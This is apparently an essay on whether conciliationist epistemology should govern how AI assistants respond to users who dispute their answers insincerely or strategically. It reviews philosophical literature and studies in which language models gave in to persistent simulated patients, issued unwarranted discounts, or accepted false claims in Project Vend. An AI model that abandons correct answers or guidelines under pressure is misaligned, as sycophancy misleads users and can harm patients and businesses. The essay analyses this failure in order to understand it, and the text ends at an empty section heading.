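# Insincere and strategic disagreement as a problem for conciliationist AI assistants

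## What does conciliationism ask, and where does it assume sincerity?

Conciliationism is the view in epistemology that when someone about as likely to be right as you are disagrees with you, you should lose some confidence and move towards their view. Its defenders had disputes between people in mind, but an AI assistant faces the same question whenever a user contradicts it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to multiply 17 by 24, the assistant correctly answers 408, and the user replies, "That's wrong." The user may have calculated 418, or may not believe the answer is wrong and just be curious whether the assistant will back down. The assistant cannot tell which, because the message is the same in either case.

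An assistant can mishandle pushback, a message that an answer is wrong or needs another look, in two ways. It can keep its mistakes by never changing its answers, or it can change them too easily and show sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Conciliationism seems to offer a principled way to avoid both errors, because it ties how much the assistant should change its answer to how reliable the objector is. But its defenders usually assume that the objection is sincere.

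### The equal weight view

Philosophers tend to state the view in terms of credence, a degree of confidence in a claim. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) uses the standard scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete confidence that the claim is true, 0 is complete confidence that it is false, and 0.5 is having no view either way. For an assistant, credence can mean the probability it would assign to an answer.

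The philosopher Adam Elga defines an epistemic peer as someone about as likely as you to be right on the question in dispute. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, contrasts this with Kelly's more demanding definition, which requires peers to match in intelligence, thoughtfulness, freedom from bias and access to the evidence. Elga's definition suits assistants better because a language model and an accountant could be right about tax questions equally often, even though they reach their answers in very different ways.

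First-order evidence bears directly on the question, as blood samples bear on a defendant's guilt. Higher-order evidence, such as a peer's disagreement, is about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a forensic expert who concludes that the samples point to guilt. Her conclusion seems to add something to the case beyond the samples themselves.

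The strongest form of conciliationism, the equal weight view, combines three claims. According to Defeat, learning that a peer disagrees gives you a reason to believe you are mistaken. According to Equal Weight, this reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are correct. According to Independence, you must not rely on your own reasoning about the disputed question to discount the peer's opinion.

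*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the usual illustration. Five people finish a meal and agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the total evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, the other that it is $45. They have divided bills like this for years, and when they differed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is especially tired tonight or has had much more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks the first friend should now give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence.

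Independence limits the grounds on which the first friend may dismiss the other answer. She could discount it because her friend has drunk too much, or did the sum once while she did it twice. She could not argue that her friend must be wrong because the answer is $43. That would beg the question, and anyone could dismiss any critic the same way, including a roomful of experts.

Philosophers often describe the outcome as splitting the difference, so that peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 both move to 0.5. The peers split the difference in their confidence, not in their answers, so neither should conclude that the shares are $44. A plain average isn't always the right response, either. In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen imagines having a credence of 0.92 and learning that a peer has arrived at 0.91. Averaging would lower the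 first credence slightly, but the near-agreement suggests that neither of them has made a mistake, so confidence should go up.

If an assistant has a credence of 0.95 in 408 and a user who is its peer has a credence of 0.05, equal weight brings the assistant to 0.5, which is a tie. An assistant that apologises and adopts 418 has gone further than the most demanding form of conciliationism requires, at least when it faces a single, equally confident peer. What the assistant should believe also doesn't settle what it should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can suspend judgment about a claim, but that suspending judgment about whether to act is much the same as not acting. An assistant at 0.5 still has to write something, and it could report its doubt or redo the sum without conceding.

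One common argument for giving a peer's opinion so much weight compares people to instruments. In Kelly's version, which he sets out before rejecting the equal weight view, two people hold equally reliable thermometers, one reading 68 degrees and the other 72. It would be unreasonable for either person to believe a reading merely because it came from their own thermometer. Christensen makes the same point with two watches of the same brand, each a year old, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20.

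A critic might object that you have to judge a dispute from inside your own mind, which you can't check from outside as you can a watch. Christensen replies with the example of two weather forecasters who have the same training, the same data and equally good records. Before they start, each should judge that if one of them put the chance of rain at 55 per cent and the other at 45, they would be equally likely to have made a mistake. Each also knows in advance that their own reasoning will seem convincing to them, so when they do disagree, the fact that it seems convincing gives neither of them grounds to change that judgment.

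Elga has a further argument, which Justin retells using the example of two copy-editors who count the mistakes in a long series of articles. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70 per cent confident of being right each time they disagreed. By the end of the series, she could be extremely confident that she was the better editor without checking any count against an independent source. Elga plausibly calls this absurd.

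### The rival views

On the steadfast view, you may keep your credence when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen argues that you might have an insight that your peer lacks and that you cannot put into words. Others, such as Richard Foley, argue that people are entitled to rely on their own faculties even when others challenge those faculties.

Jennifer Lackey defends the justificationist view, on which the right response to disagreement depends on how well justified your belief was to begin with. Lackey would conciliate over the restaurant bill, but not with a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. You know more about your own alertness and sincerity than about your colleague's, so in a dispute that strange, the problem is more likely to be on the colleague's side.

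Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which the first-order evidence still matters after the peers learn that they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces his main example, in which the evidence supports a credence of only 0.3, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, they both end up at 0.8, which Kelly finds implausible as a reasonable credence.

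Conciliationism is still disputed. Justin notes that one critic has written an "obituary" for it and that another sees "no hope" for it. In his own defence of the view, he argues that it probably follows if higher-order evidence should change what people believe about the question itself, but he regards that condition as unsettled.

### Honesty as a stipulation

Sincerity is part of Lackey's theory, but more often philosophers build it into the cases they describe. The clearest example is in Feldman's (2007) *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, where he uses it against the appeal to private evidence. Two people with comparable eyesight stand at a window overlooking a college quad. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of it, and the other sees nobody there. Feldman adds that "we know each other to be honest". He says both should suspend judgment once they have told each other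 what they see, because either one is seeing things or the other is missing something, and neither has any idea which.

The verdict depends on the remark about honesty. Without it, the second person might see the dean perfectly well and deny it as a prank. The first person can rule out that she is playing a prank herself, but not that her companion is. This removes the symmetry that was supposed to make both of them suspend judgment, even though their eyesight is still equally good.

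Christensen makes the same assumption in a case about a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket carries three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. You add up the numbers on a friend's ticket, find that the total does not match the winning number, and remain almost certain that the ticket lost. Your friend then adds them up herself and announces that she has won. Christensen thinks your confidence should drop a lot, but only insofar as you can discount the chance that she is joking, "so that this really is a case of disagreement". He adds the same condition to a case about two people with a rare ability to see at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime.

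The lottery case depends heavily on the proviso. If one in a thousand holders of losing tickets would claim a win for fun, a million tickets would produce about a thousand false claims and a single true one. Your friend's skill at addition would hardly matter, because most people who said what she said would not be reporting a sum.

A footnote in Christensen's *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) contains a similar clause about disagreement among philosophers. Christensen assumes that their stated views reflect an "ordinary and honest appraisal" of the arguments, which excludes joking, among other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with a dispute between siblings about where the piano stood in their childhood home. It describes the sister who disagrees as "about as honest, forthright, and good at remembering" as you are, listing honesty alongside memory as if they were the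 same sort of qualification.

It would be unfair to say that Christensen overlooked insincerity. In the 2011 paper he lists several ways in which two people could announce different answers without sincerely disagreeing: one of them might be joking, or lying for the thrill of it, or running a psychological experiment. He observes that you can rule these out for yourself and not for your friend. In the ordinary bill case, though, Christensen thinks they barely matter. People often slip in mental arithmetic and very seldom lie about it over dinner, so a slip is overwhelmingly the likelier explanation, and being able to clear yourself of lying favours your own answer only "a tiny bit". (Such explanations count for much more when one party claims something wild, and philosophers dispute whether a conciliationist may appeal to them without breaching Independence.)

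This is a reasonable defence of the dinner case, but it rests on an estimate of how often friends say false things about sums. Anyone who applies the equal weight view to an assistant needs a new estimate for the assistant's users. Christensen counts false statements made as an experiment among the exotic possibilities, but it is ordinary for people to make them to a chatbot.

The problem is harder to see in the thermometer analogy than in the cases. A thermometer can be badly calibrated or broken, but it does not measure 68 and then display 72 to influence your beliefs or test your reaction. Its track record covers the whole process, from sensing the temperature to displaying it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the analogy, people likewise take in information and produce attitudes such as belief and disbelief. But a listener cannot observe those attitudes directly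 and has to infer them from what the speaker chooses to say.

### Two conditions in one word

The word "peer" therefore combines two conditions, that the person is likely to be right and that the person reports what they think. Someone can meet either condition without meeting the other. A small child may say exactly what she thinks about chemistry and nearly always be mistaken. A first-rate chemist may enjoy telling students that their correct answers are wrong, in which case her "no" to a student may reveal nothing about her actual view, though that view would be well worth knowing.

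Definitions of peerhood mostly concern the first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of the main factors that make someone likely to answer a question correctly includes cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, attentiveness and freedom from distraction and bias. The factors on the list concern how the person reaches an answer rather than what they then say about it, with the possible exception of "intellectual virtues", which might cover both.

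The same source also describes a conditional peer, someone who you think, before hearing their view, would be as likely as you to be right if they turned out to disbelieve your claim. An assistant that reads "That's wrong" has learned that the user typed those words, not that the user disbelieves the answer. If the user does disbelieve it, the assistant can ask how good the user's judgment is, but otherwise the definition doesn't apply.

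The friends at dinner meet both conditions. Their shared track record is made up of answers they announced to each other, so it reflects their candour as well as their arithmetic. In Christensen's 2011 version, they have checked past disputes with a calculator, which would have exposed a friend who made up figures as unreliable. Both also want the bill divided correctly. The friend who says $45 is proposing to pay two dollars more herself, so it is hard to see what she would gain by inventing the figure.

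An anonymous user may offer none of this. The user and the assistant often have no record of earlier disputes and no calculator they have agreed to consult. The user may have no stake in the answer being right, and can reject a correct answer for amusement without risking a friendship. None of this shows that the user is insincere. Many people who write "That's wrong" surely believe it, and some know the subject far better than the assistant does. But the features that made honesty a safe assumption at dinner are missing, and doing well on the first condition does not make up for their absence, since a user who proves to be a professor of mathematics could still be testing the assistant.

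### Known peers and unknown users

Even between people, known peers may be hard to find. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that real disputes rarely fit the pattern philosophers discuss, which has four conditions. The two people must hold incompatible beliefs about the same claim, have the same relevant evidence, be equally disposed to respond to it well, and have good reason to think that all of this is so.

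King finds the evidence condition hard to meet even if only arguments count as evidence. He describes two metaphysicians who know the literature well and have discussed their differences at conferences and by letter. They know overlapping but not identical sets of arguments, so they are not peers in the strict sense. To get a pair who might qualify, King has to imagine philosophers who read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking. If intuitions and experiences also count as evidence, even that pair falls short when their intuitions differ. Equal ability is also hard to establish, since it can depend on logical skill, practised perception or background beliefs about which sources to trust, and the track records that would settle the matter are often unavailable.

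King says little about the remaining condition, that the two people really disagree. He thinks people often clearly meet it, and his one caveat is that they may be using a key word in different senses. For an assistant, this may be the least certain of the four conditions to hold. King does mention honesty later, but as one of the virtues, along with carefulness and freedom from bias, that make a person a more reliable judge of evidence. Someone can be scrupulously honest in weighing the evidence and still misreport their conclusion.

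King thinks that unclarity about who is better placed can also call a belief into question, and he recommends that philosophers study that unclarity instead of perfect parity. One could use his argument to reject conciliationism for assistants, on the ground that a user and a language model will almost never be known peers, but he does not go that far. Justin sets the issue aside because he agrees with other writers that the notion of a peer applies to actual disputes. He adds that idealised cases are a useful starting point for messier ones, even if they are fictions.

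The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "unknown cases" for disputes in which you cannot say how the other person compares with you. For example, a neighbour might disagree with you about whether property taxes will go up next year, and you may have little idea how much she knows about local politics or how long she has thought about the question. The entry tentatively suggests that you should respond to her just as you would to a peer, and compares the case to body weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you have no idea which of them is heavier, you should decide as you would if they did. According to Christensen, Foley holds instead that if you lack special information about the other person, a conflict of opinion does not oblige you even to suspend judgment.

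The assistant does not know most of its users, and for their competence the comparison with body weight is at least plausible. A stranger could be better or worse informed than the assistant, and these possibilities can offset each other. Doubt about sincerity does not balance out in this way, because nobody can be more than sincere, so nothing offsets the chance that an objection is feigned. An assistant that gives a stranger the weight of a peer has therefore already assumed that the stranger is telling the truth about what they think.

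## Why would a user feign disagreement with an assistant?

A user who tells an assistant it is wrong may well believe it, but people have plenty of other reasons to say so. Feigned (or insincere) disagreement means saying an answer is wrong without believing it is. Strategic disagreement means disagreeing to get a result, whether or not you believe what you say. A customer who invents a complaint to get a refund is being both insincere and strategic. A customer who thinks the shop owes her a refund, and words her complaint for maximum effect, is being strategic but not insincere.

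Three questions help to sort the cases: whether the user believes the objection, what the user wants, and whether the user would mind the assistant knowing this. The last affects what an assistant can learn by asking. A user with nothing to hide will probably explain what they are doing, but one who needs the pretence to work has a reason to keep it up.

| Kind of case | Believes the objection? | Wants | Would mind the assistant knowing? |
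|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a different answer | No | A refund, discount, prescription or better grade | Yes |
| Testing | No | To see how the assistant responds | Usually, until the test is over |
| Winning or showing allegiance | No, or has no settled view | To come out on top, or to support a side | Often |
| Devil's advocacy or teaching | No | A stronger argument or a clearer explanation | Usually not |
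| Sincere but strategic | Yes | The result they think is right | Only about the tactics |

These are the typical answers, and a real user may have several motives at once.

### Getting a different answer

Suppose a college uses an assistant to mark essays, and it gives a student a B. She thinks the mark is fair, because the second half of her essay is thin, but she needs an A to keep her scholarship. So she writes, "You've misjudged this. The argument is A-grade work." She wouldn't want the assistant to know that she agrees with the B, because it would then have no reason to raise her mark.

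Users can ask for what they want without feigning disagreement. If the student had written "Could I have an A anyway?", she would have been making an honest request. Users can also influence an assistant just by revealing what they would like to hear. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 language models about choices between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat. On average, the models endorsed an option 24 percentage points more often when the user claimed to have already settled on it than when the user simply asked whether it was the better choice.

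Patients often have stronger reasons to press for the answer they want. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, had 19 language models play a doctor while another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played a patient who wanted something that medical guidelines advise against. The patient asked for opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for what looked like viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a migraine-like headache with no warning signs. The doctor's instructions included the relevant guidelines. The patient's instructions were never to accept a refusal and to return to the request after every reply, for ten exchanges. In each encounter the patient relied mainly on one of five tactics:

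- expressing fear of a catastrophe
- mentioning friends or other doctors who had supposedly provided the treatment
- challenging the doctor's judgment
- treating the treatment as already decided
- citing supposed studies

Each model went through 75 encounters, for a total of 1,425. The doctors gave in to a little over a third of the requests, though Mistral Medium 3.1 always agreed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never did. The doctors agreed to 44.0 per cent of requests for CT scans, 37.9 per cent for antibiotics and 27.2 per cent for opioids. GPT-5 always refused opioids and antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52 per cent of the headache cases.

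The choice of tactic made little difference, with success rates between 35.1 and 39.3 per cent, although the study was too small to reliably detect gaps of less than about 15 percentage points. A panel of three language models judged the outcomes. Two physicians checked 95 of the conversations and almost always agreed with the panel about whether the doctor had given in.

Persistence would therefore have worked on many of the models available in October 2025, when the researchers ran the study. The results are weaker evidence about whether the patient changed the doctor's assessment, because Peng and colleagues measured only what the doctor agreed to provide. A doctor can order a scan they still think is unnecessary to end an argument.

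In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop had real customers and stock, and they told Claude to make a profit. Staff haggled with it over the messaging service Slack and talked it into issuing many discount codes. Other customers then cited those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

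The model was less responsive to good advice. When one customer pointed out that it was charging $3.00 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that stocked the same drink for free, the model changed nothing. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off when they were nearly all of its customers. The model praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that training the model to be helpful had made it grant requests far too readily.

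Anthropic did not record what the customers believed, and much of this was probably ordinary haggling. But a model that gives discounts to people who just ask also gives them to people who pretend the price is a mistake. Users have the same temptation to pretend wherever an assistant can grant something of value. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tests customer-service agents against users seeking refunds, rebookings and billing concessions that company policy forbids.

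### Testing the assistant

A journalist writing about chatbots asks one of them who wrote *Middlemarch*. It correctly names George Eliot, and she replies, "No, it was Jane Austen." She knows this is false and wants to see how the assistant responds. She would not want it to detect the test, at least until she has finished, because it might then treat her differently from ordinary users.

A tester does not need the assistant to give in, unlike the student who wants an A. A developer may hope it stands firm, a journalist may get a better story if it gives in, and a merely curious user may not care.

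Testing can also be hard to separate from playing. A second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools for checking prices and tracking customers. The shop became much better at dealing with people acting in good faith, but some of the staff still found it easy to fool.

When staff were voting on a name for a second AI agent, which was to act as the shop's chief executive, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for that name, and the model accepted this. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the model announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. According to Anthropic, the staff were having fun, but they were also exposing flaws that could cause real problems elsewhere. When their interest faded,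 the company handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found their own ways of getting things for free.

Many tests involve no human user. The patient in the SycoEval-EM encounters was a program with no headache, so it makes little sense to ask whether it believed it needed a scan. The people who wrote its instructions knew that the guidelines advised against one. Every encounter was therefore a test, even though it imitated a patient trying to get treatment. A real patient could send the same words to a clinic's assistant, and whether the assistant could tell the difference is a separate question.

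### Winning and taking sides

Two flatmates are arguing about whether unemployment rose during a former president's term. One of them asks an assistant, which correctly says that it fell. He finds the figures convincing, but he has been defending the opposite view all evening, so he types, "That's wrong, it went up." He wants the assistant to back him in front of his flatmate, and he doesn't want either of them to know he has changed his mind. Another user, alone, might type the same words just to express dislike of the president, without caring much how the assistant interpreted them.

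In *Disagreement or Badmouthing?*, the philosopher Michael Hannon argues that a lot of political disagreement is insincere, because people often state false or doubtful claims to cheer for their own side, much as sports fans do. He describes a survey that showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which crowd was larger. Trump supporters were seven times as likely as Clinton voters to choose Trump's visibly smaller crowd. Hannon thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that they misjudged the photographs.

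Most survey questions lack such an obvious answer, so researchers have tried paying people to be accurate. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments on factual questions that tend to divide Democrats from Republicans. Hannon reports that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by at least 60 per cent. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for admitting ignorance, the gap shrank by 80 to 100 per cent. Hannon argues that the money should have made no difference if people had sincerely believed their original answers.

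The extra effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that some people had no idea what the correct answer was and chose whatever flattered their party. These people said something they did not believe, as did those who knew the answer and hid it, but only the second group secretly agreed with the other side. Hannon accepts both explanations, but he also thinks that many voters have no stable political beliefs to misreport. In one study he cites, Democrats approved of a harsh welfare policy when they heard that their party supported it, and of a generous one when they heard that their party supported that. Republicans did the same, and members of both parties insisted that they were judging the policy on its merits. There may be no clear answer to whether people like these believe what they are saying.

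Neil Levy and Robert Ross object that paid respondents may know the mainstream view and merely claim to share it to get the money, in which case the unpaid answers were the sincere ones. Hannon replies in a footnote that the questions included some that favoured each party, and that many had no obvious mainstream answer. This reply is only partly convincing, because someone who distrusts the official unemployment figures could still guess that the researchers would use them to mark the answers.

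Asking about the future can make this kind of guessing harder. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation a year ahead, in one survey before the 2024 presidential election and another after it. Some participants received a fixed follow-up payment of $4, while others could earn up to $10 for an accurate forecast. The accuracy payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' expectations by about 70 per cent. Participants couldn't have looked up the answer, but they could still have given the figure they thought experts would choose.

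The political scientist Matthew Graham also paid people for economic forecasts, after Trump's win, but found no evidence that they were giving insincere answers for partisan reasons, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Graham has since reanalysed 44 studies covering 242 survey questions. According to a summary, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, treatments meant to discourage such answers reduced the measured gap between the parties by about 25 per cent on average. The effect was no larger among people with stronger party loyalties, which is surprising if people give such answers to cheer for their party.

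The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to political disagreement in general. Insincere answers seem to be common enough to distort surveys, but most of the measured gap usually remains when researchers try to discourage them. Hannon himself says he is not claiming that political disagreements are mostly insincere.

It is also unclear how far this applies to assistants. A survey respondent can expect researchers to count the answer and perhaps publish the totals, whereas someone chatting in private has no obvious audience. But a user can post a screenshot of an assistant agreeing with them, which might be more satisfying than answering a survey.

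### Devil's advocates and teachers

Feigned disagreement can also be cooperative. Suppose a law student asks an assistant whether a contract makes a builder liable for a subcontractor's mistakes. The assistant says it does. She agrees, but replies, "That's wrong, the clause only covers the builder's own staff," because she expects the other side to argue this in a practice trial and wants to hear the best answer. She would happily tell the assistant this, but she may not think to.

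A teacher might have more reason to hide the pretence at first. He could show a class an assistant's correct proof on the screen and tell the assistant that the third step is invalid, hoping it will explain why the step works. Announcing the plan would spoil the demonstration, but he would not mind revealing it afterwards.

The law student and the teacher both lose out if the assistant gives in. The law student goes into her practice trial without a reply, and the teacher's class watches the assistant abandon a correct proof. The student who wants an A also says something they do not believe, but that student gains if the assistant gives in. The law student and the teacher want what a sincere critic usually wants: for the assistant to consider the objection properly and end up with the right answer.

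### Sincere believers who argue strategically

In the reverse case, the user believes the objection but is not honest about the reasons for it. Suppose a man has had sinus pain for eight days and is convinced that antibiotics would cure it. When an assistant advises against them, he falsely claims that his previous doctor always prescribed them. He would not mind the assistant knowing that he believes in antibiotics, only that he lied about the doctor.

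Peng and colleagues describe the pressure in their simulations as "legitimate", meaning that it is a normal part of clinical practice and not deliberate exploitation. Many real patients who demand a scan are presumably frightened and sincerely believe they need one. The simulated patient's lines would be equally plausible coming from them or from someone only pretending to be worried.

Strategic behavior is therefore not always a sign of insincerity. A customer with a valid claim may exaggerate her anger because two polite messages didn't work. A sincere objection may also come with dishonest support. The man with sinus pain means what he says about antibiotics, but his story about the doctor is worthless as evidence.

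### How common each kind is

There is no good measurement of how often real users feign disagreement with assistants for any of these reasons. Simulations like SycoEval-EM measure how models respond to a persistent patient, not how many patients persist or how many of those believe what they say. The customers in the first phase of Project Vend were real, but most of them worked for Anthropic, which made the model and notes that they immediately tried to get it to misbehave. The survey experiments come closest to measuring insincerity, but the people in them were answering a researcher's questions about politics.

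Feigned disagreements are hard to count from chat logs, because the logs record only what users said, not what they believed. Asking users afterwards would help with devil's advocates and most testers, who have little reason to lie. It would work badly for people who pretended to disagree to get a refund, so such a survey would probably undercount the users who matter most to a business.

A single overall figure for how often users feign disagreement would be of limited use. People can gain something by pretending at a refund desk, while someone who asks for help with a recipe usually wants the dish to turn out well. The figure can also change over time at one service. Discounts at Anthropic's shop fell by about 80 per cent after the company added an AI manager, but Anthropic says that better instructions and staff starting to tire of pressing for deals also helped.

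## Does disagreement that nobody believes count as evidence?

A message that contradicts an assistant can show that someone disagrees and give reasons for disagreeing. If the sender is pretending, the message doesn't reflect a real disagreement, but its reasons are as good or bad as if the sender were sincere. A valid proof, for example, is still valid even if the person who sends it thinks it is nonsense.

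Suppose a user asks an assistant to solve 4 − 3x = 19. The assistant copies out the equation, then writes −3x = 15 on line 2 and x = 5 on line 3. The correct answer is −5. The user hasn't checked the work and assumes it is right, but he wants to see how the assistant handles criticism. If he writes "You're wrong", he has told it nothing about the equation. If he writes "You dropped the minus sign in line 3", he has invented an objection that happens to be true, and the assistant can confirm it by checking line 3, without knowing what he believes. If the assistant had written x = −5, it could have found in the same way that the objection was false.

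An insincere "You're wrong" might still lead the assistant to recheck its work and find a mistake. But a random reminder to recheck could do the same, and nobody would treat that as a sign that the answer was wrong.

Many reasons are harder to separate from the person who gives them. Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that it has miscalculated a deadline: "I got the letter on 3 March, so my thirty days end on 2 April." The assistant can check the counting, but it has only the tenant's word for the date. If the tenant made the date up, the counting is still correct, but it is no evidence of the real deadline. The assistant can still use the reasoning in an insincere objection, along with any facts it can check itself.

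Another person's belief can stand in for evidence you lack, but it may become redundant once you have that evidence yourself. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, a 2005 paper that defends a steadfast view, compares this to how car insurers use a driver's age. They consider age because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly, but an insurer that knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove would no longer need to know her age.

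Kelly does not consider this decisive, and conciliationists can reasonably reply that you can have all the evidence and still misjudge it. Suppose a mathematician tells an assistant that step 40 of a long proof is invalid, but the assistant checks the step and finds nothing wrong. If she means it, the assistant should still worry that it has missed something, but it has no such reason to worry if she is pretending. Pretence therefore does very little to weaken the remark about the minus sign, which anyone can check at a glance, but it does much more to weaken an objection to a step that the assistant might easily misread.

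### Dissenters who might have existed

All this assumes that an opinion counts as evidence only if someone holds it, which Kelly gives a reason to question. He argues that whether anyone actually disagrees with you can be an accident unrelated to the truth. A tyrant might have killed everyone who would have disagreed, or people might just happen to agree. Philosophers are divided over Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. Kelly imagines another world with the same arguments in which everyone who has studied the problem favours one box. He doubts that a student who has mastered the arguments should reach a different view in that world than in ours.

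If merely possible disagreement can matter as much as actual disagreement, perhaps feigned disagreement matters too, because a user who falsely claims to disagree at least reminds the assistant that a sensible person could. Kelly instead concludes that possible and actual disagreement challenge a belief only to the extent that good reasons support them. On this view, an insincere user's argument counts for whatever it is worth, but a bare "You're wrong" gains no force from the possibility that someone might have meant it.

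He points out that philosophers take arguments for doubting that other minds exist seriously, although he knows of no contemporary philosopher who really believes she can't tell whether anyone else has a mind. He thinks real defenders of a view are useful partly because they force others to notice how strong the case for it is. A convincing devil's advocate could presumably do much of this too.

Conciliationists cannot accept Kelly's answer, because they think a peer's disagreement matters in itself. But they cannot count every possible dissenter either, because a peer could have disagreed with almost anything you believe, and you would have to suspend judgment about nearly everything. Barnett and Li, in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, look for a principled line between these extremes. In their version of the tyrant case, the tyrant executes 1,000 people who would have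 come to believe a claim, leaving 1,000 survivors who all reject it. Survivors who know what he did should be troubled, even though merely realising that a peer could have disagreed should not trouble anyone.

They argue that the difference lies in how you find the dissenting opinions. They imagine a warehouse containing a million coins. Each has the same claim on one side and its denial on the other, and each is more likely to land with the true side up. You flip one and get the claim. Your friend Nina then searches for coins that landed on the denial and lists a hundred of them. Her list should not worry you, because she could have compiled it even if the vast majority of the coins had landed on the claim. You would have reason to worry if you had instead looked at the hundred coins nearest the door and most showed the denial.

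Barnett and Li turn this into a criterion. A way of collecting opinions is good to the extent that it is no more likely to produce a dissenting opinion than an arbitrary peer is to hold one. Some real disagreement fails this criterion. In one of their cases, you take a maths test with a million people who each get 90 per cent of such problems right. You ask the teacher whether anyone disagreed with your answer to question 17, and she lists 100 people who did. About 100,000 people would have got it wrong even if you were right, so she could have listed 100 either way. Suppose instead that you ask only the person in the next seat, and she disagrees. If the question has just two possible answers, you are as likely as she is to have made the mistake.

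Barnett and Li's test clearly implies that pretended disagreement is not evidence, though they do not discuss pretending. The journalist who says "Jane Austen" when an assistant correctly names George Eliot chose her answer because it contradicts the assistant's, so her message was bound to express dissent whatever people like her actually think about who wrote *Middlemarch*. Her answer is selected in the same way as when you look at your own opinion and imagine a peer with the opposite one, which Barnett and Li treat as cherry-picking. A conciliationist can therefore give weight to a sincere peer's disagreement and none to a known pretender's without having to explain why actual opinions are special.

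Disagreement has to reflect someone's honest judgment to count as evidence, but that person need not be the speaker. A medical student might agree with an assistant that an infection is bacterial but type, "No, it's viral," because her consultant thinks so and she wants to see the assistant's reply. If the assistant knew the whole story, it should take the consultant's opinion seriously, even though the student is only pretending to disagree.

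### Evidence of error or a claim on the listener

Barnett and Li treat a peer's opinion much like a reading from a reliable instrument. The philosopher Fabienne Peter thinks that disagreement also involves a relationship between people. In *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation* (2012), she argues that deliberation is valuable partly because participants are accountable to one another, not only because it can make their beliefs more accurate. She calls the underlying idea the accountability thesis.

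In their 2026 critique, *Conciliation without Command*, Chaturvedi and Kashyap explain the thesis with a distinction from Stephen Darwall. A doctor who advises you to stop smoking is pointing to facts about smoking, which would give you a reason to stop no matter who mentioned them. Someone who says "Get off my foot!" is making a demand they have the standing to make. On their reading of Peter, a peer who disagrees with you resembles the person whose foot you are standing on, because the peer's claim itself gives you a reason to revise your belief.

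Pretence is a bigger problem for this account than for the evidential one. If disagreement matters because it is evidence of error, a known pretender has supplied none. But people can make demands they don't mean. An officer who privately hopes his troops will ignore an order has still given it. If a peer's claim binds you because of the peer's standing, a pretender's claim might bind you as much as a sincere critic's, which would be an odd result. Peter may be able to avoid this result, because she also holds that peers are accountable to the truth, and a pretender fails to meet that obligation. Even so, a listener can object to this failure only after discovering the pretence.

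Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue that evidence explains the pressure to conciliate without appeal to demands. In one example, a logician called Gargi has a credence of 0.9 that a conclusion follows from some premises, but learns that she has taken a drug that makes her right only half the time, however confident she feels. Nobody is making a demand on her, but she should still drop to 0.5, just as she would if an equally reliable logician had a credence of 0.1. They add that you should lose confidence if you discover that a peer reached the opposite conclusion without having heard of you. The peer's conclusion is still evidence even if the peer has since died and cannot hold you to account.

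When a peer disagrees with you, their opinion casts doubt on your answer and also supports theirs. Suppose the options on a multiple-choice question are 23, 25, 28 and 29. You choose 28 and an equally reliable peer chooses 25. You should now think 25 is more likely than 23 or 29, because nobody chose those.

If the peer secretly got 28 as well and said 25 as a joke, the joke provides no genuine support for 25. You might still be reasonable to lose confidence if you had no reason to suspect a joke, just as Gargi would be reasonable to become less confident that a harmless pill is safe because of a false warning label. In that sense, undetected pretence is misleading evidence. It affects a rational listener only because the listener mistakes it for sincere disagreement, and it stops doing so once the listener finds out.

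The critique is convincing about belief, but Chaturvedi and Kashyap leave room for other obligations. They draw on Will Fleisher's account of shared practices such as scientific inquiry, in which participants may have a right to a reply, not just to silent consideration. An assistant could therefore owe a serious answer to the law student who plays devil's advocate about a builder's contract, without being obliged to change its credence. It is less clear that someone who contradicts an assistant for amusement is taking part in a shared inquiry.

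### True arguments, selectively chosen

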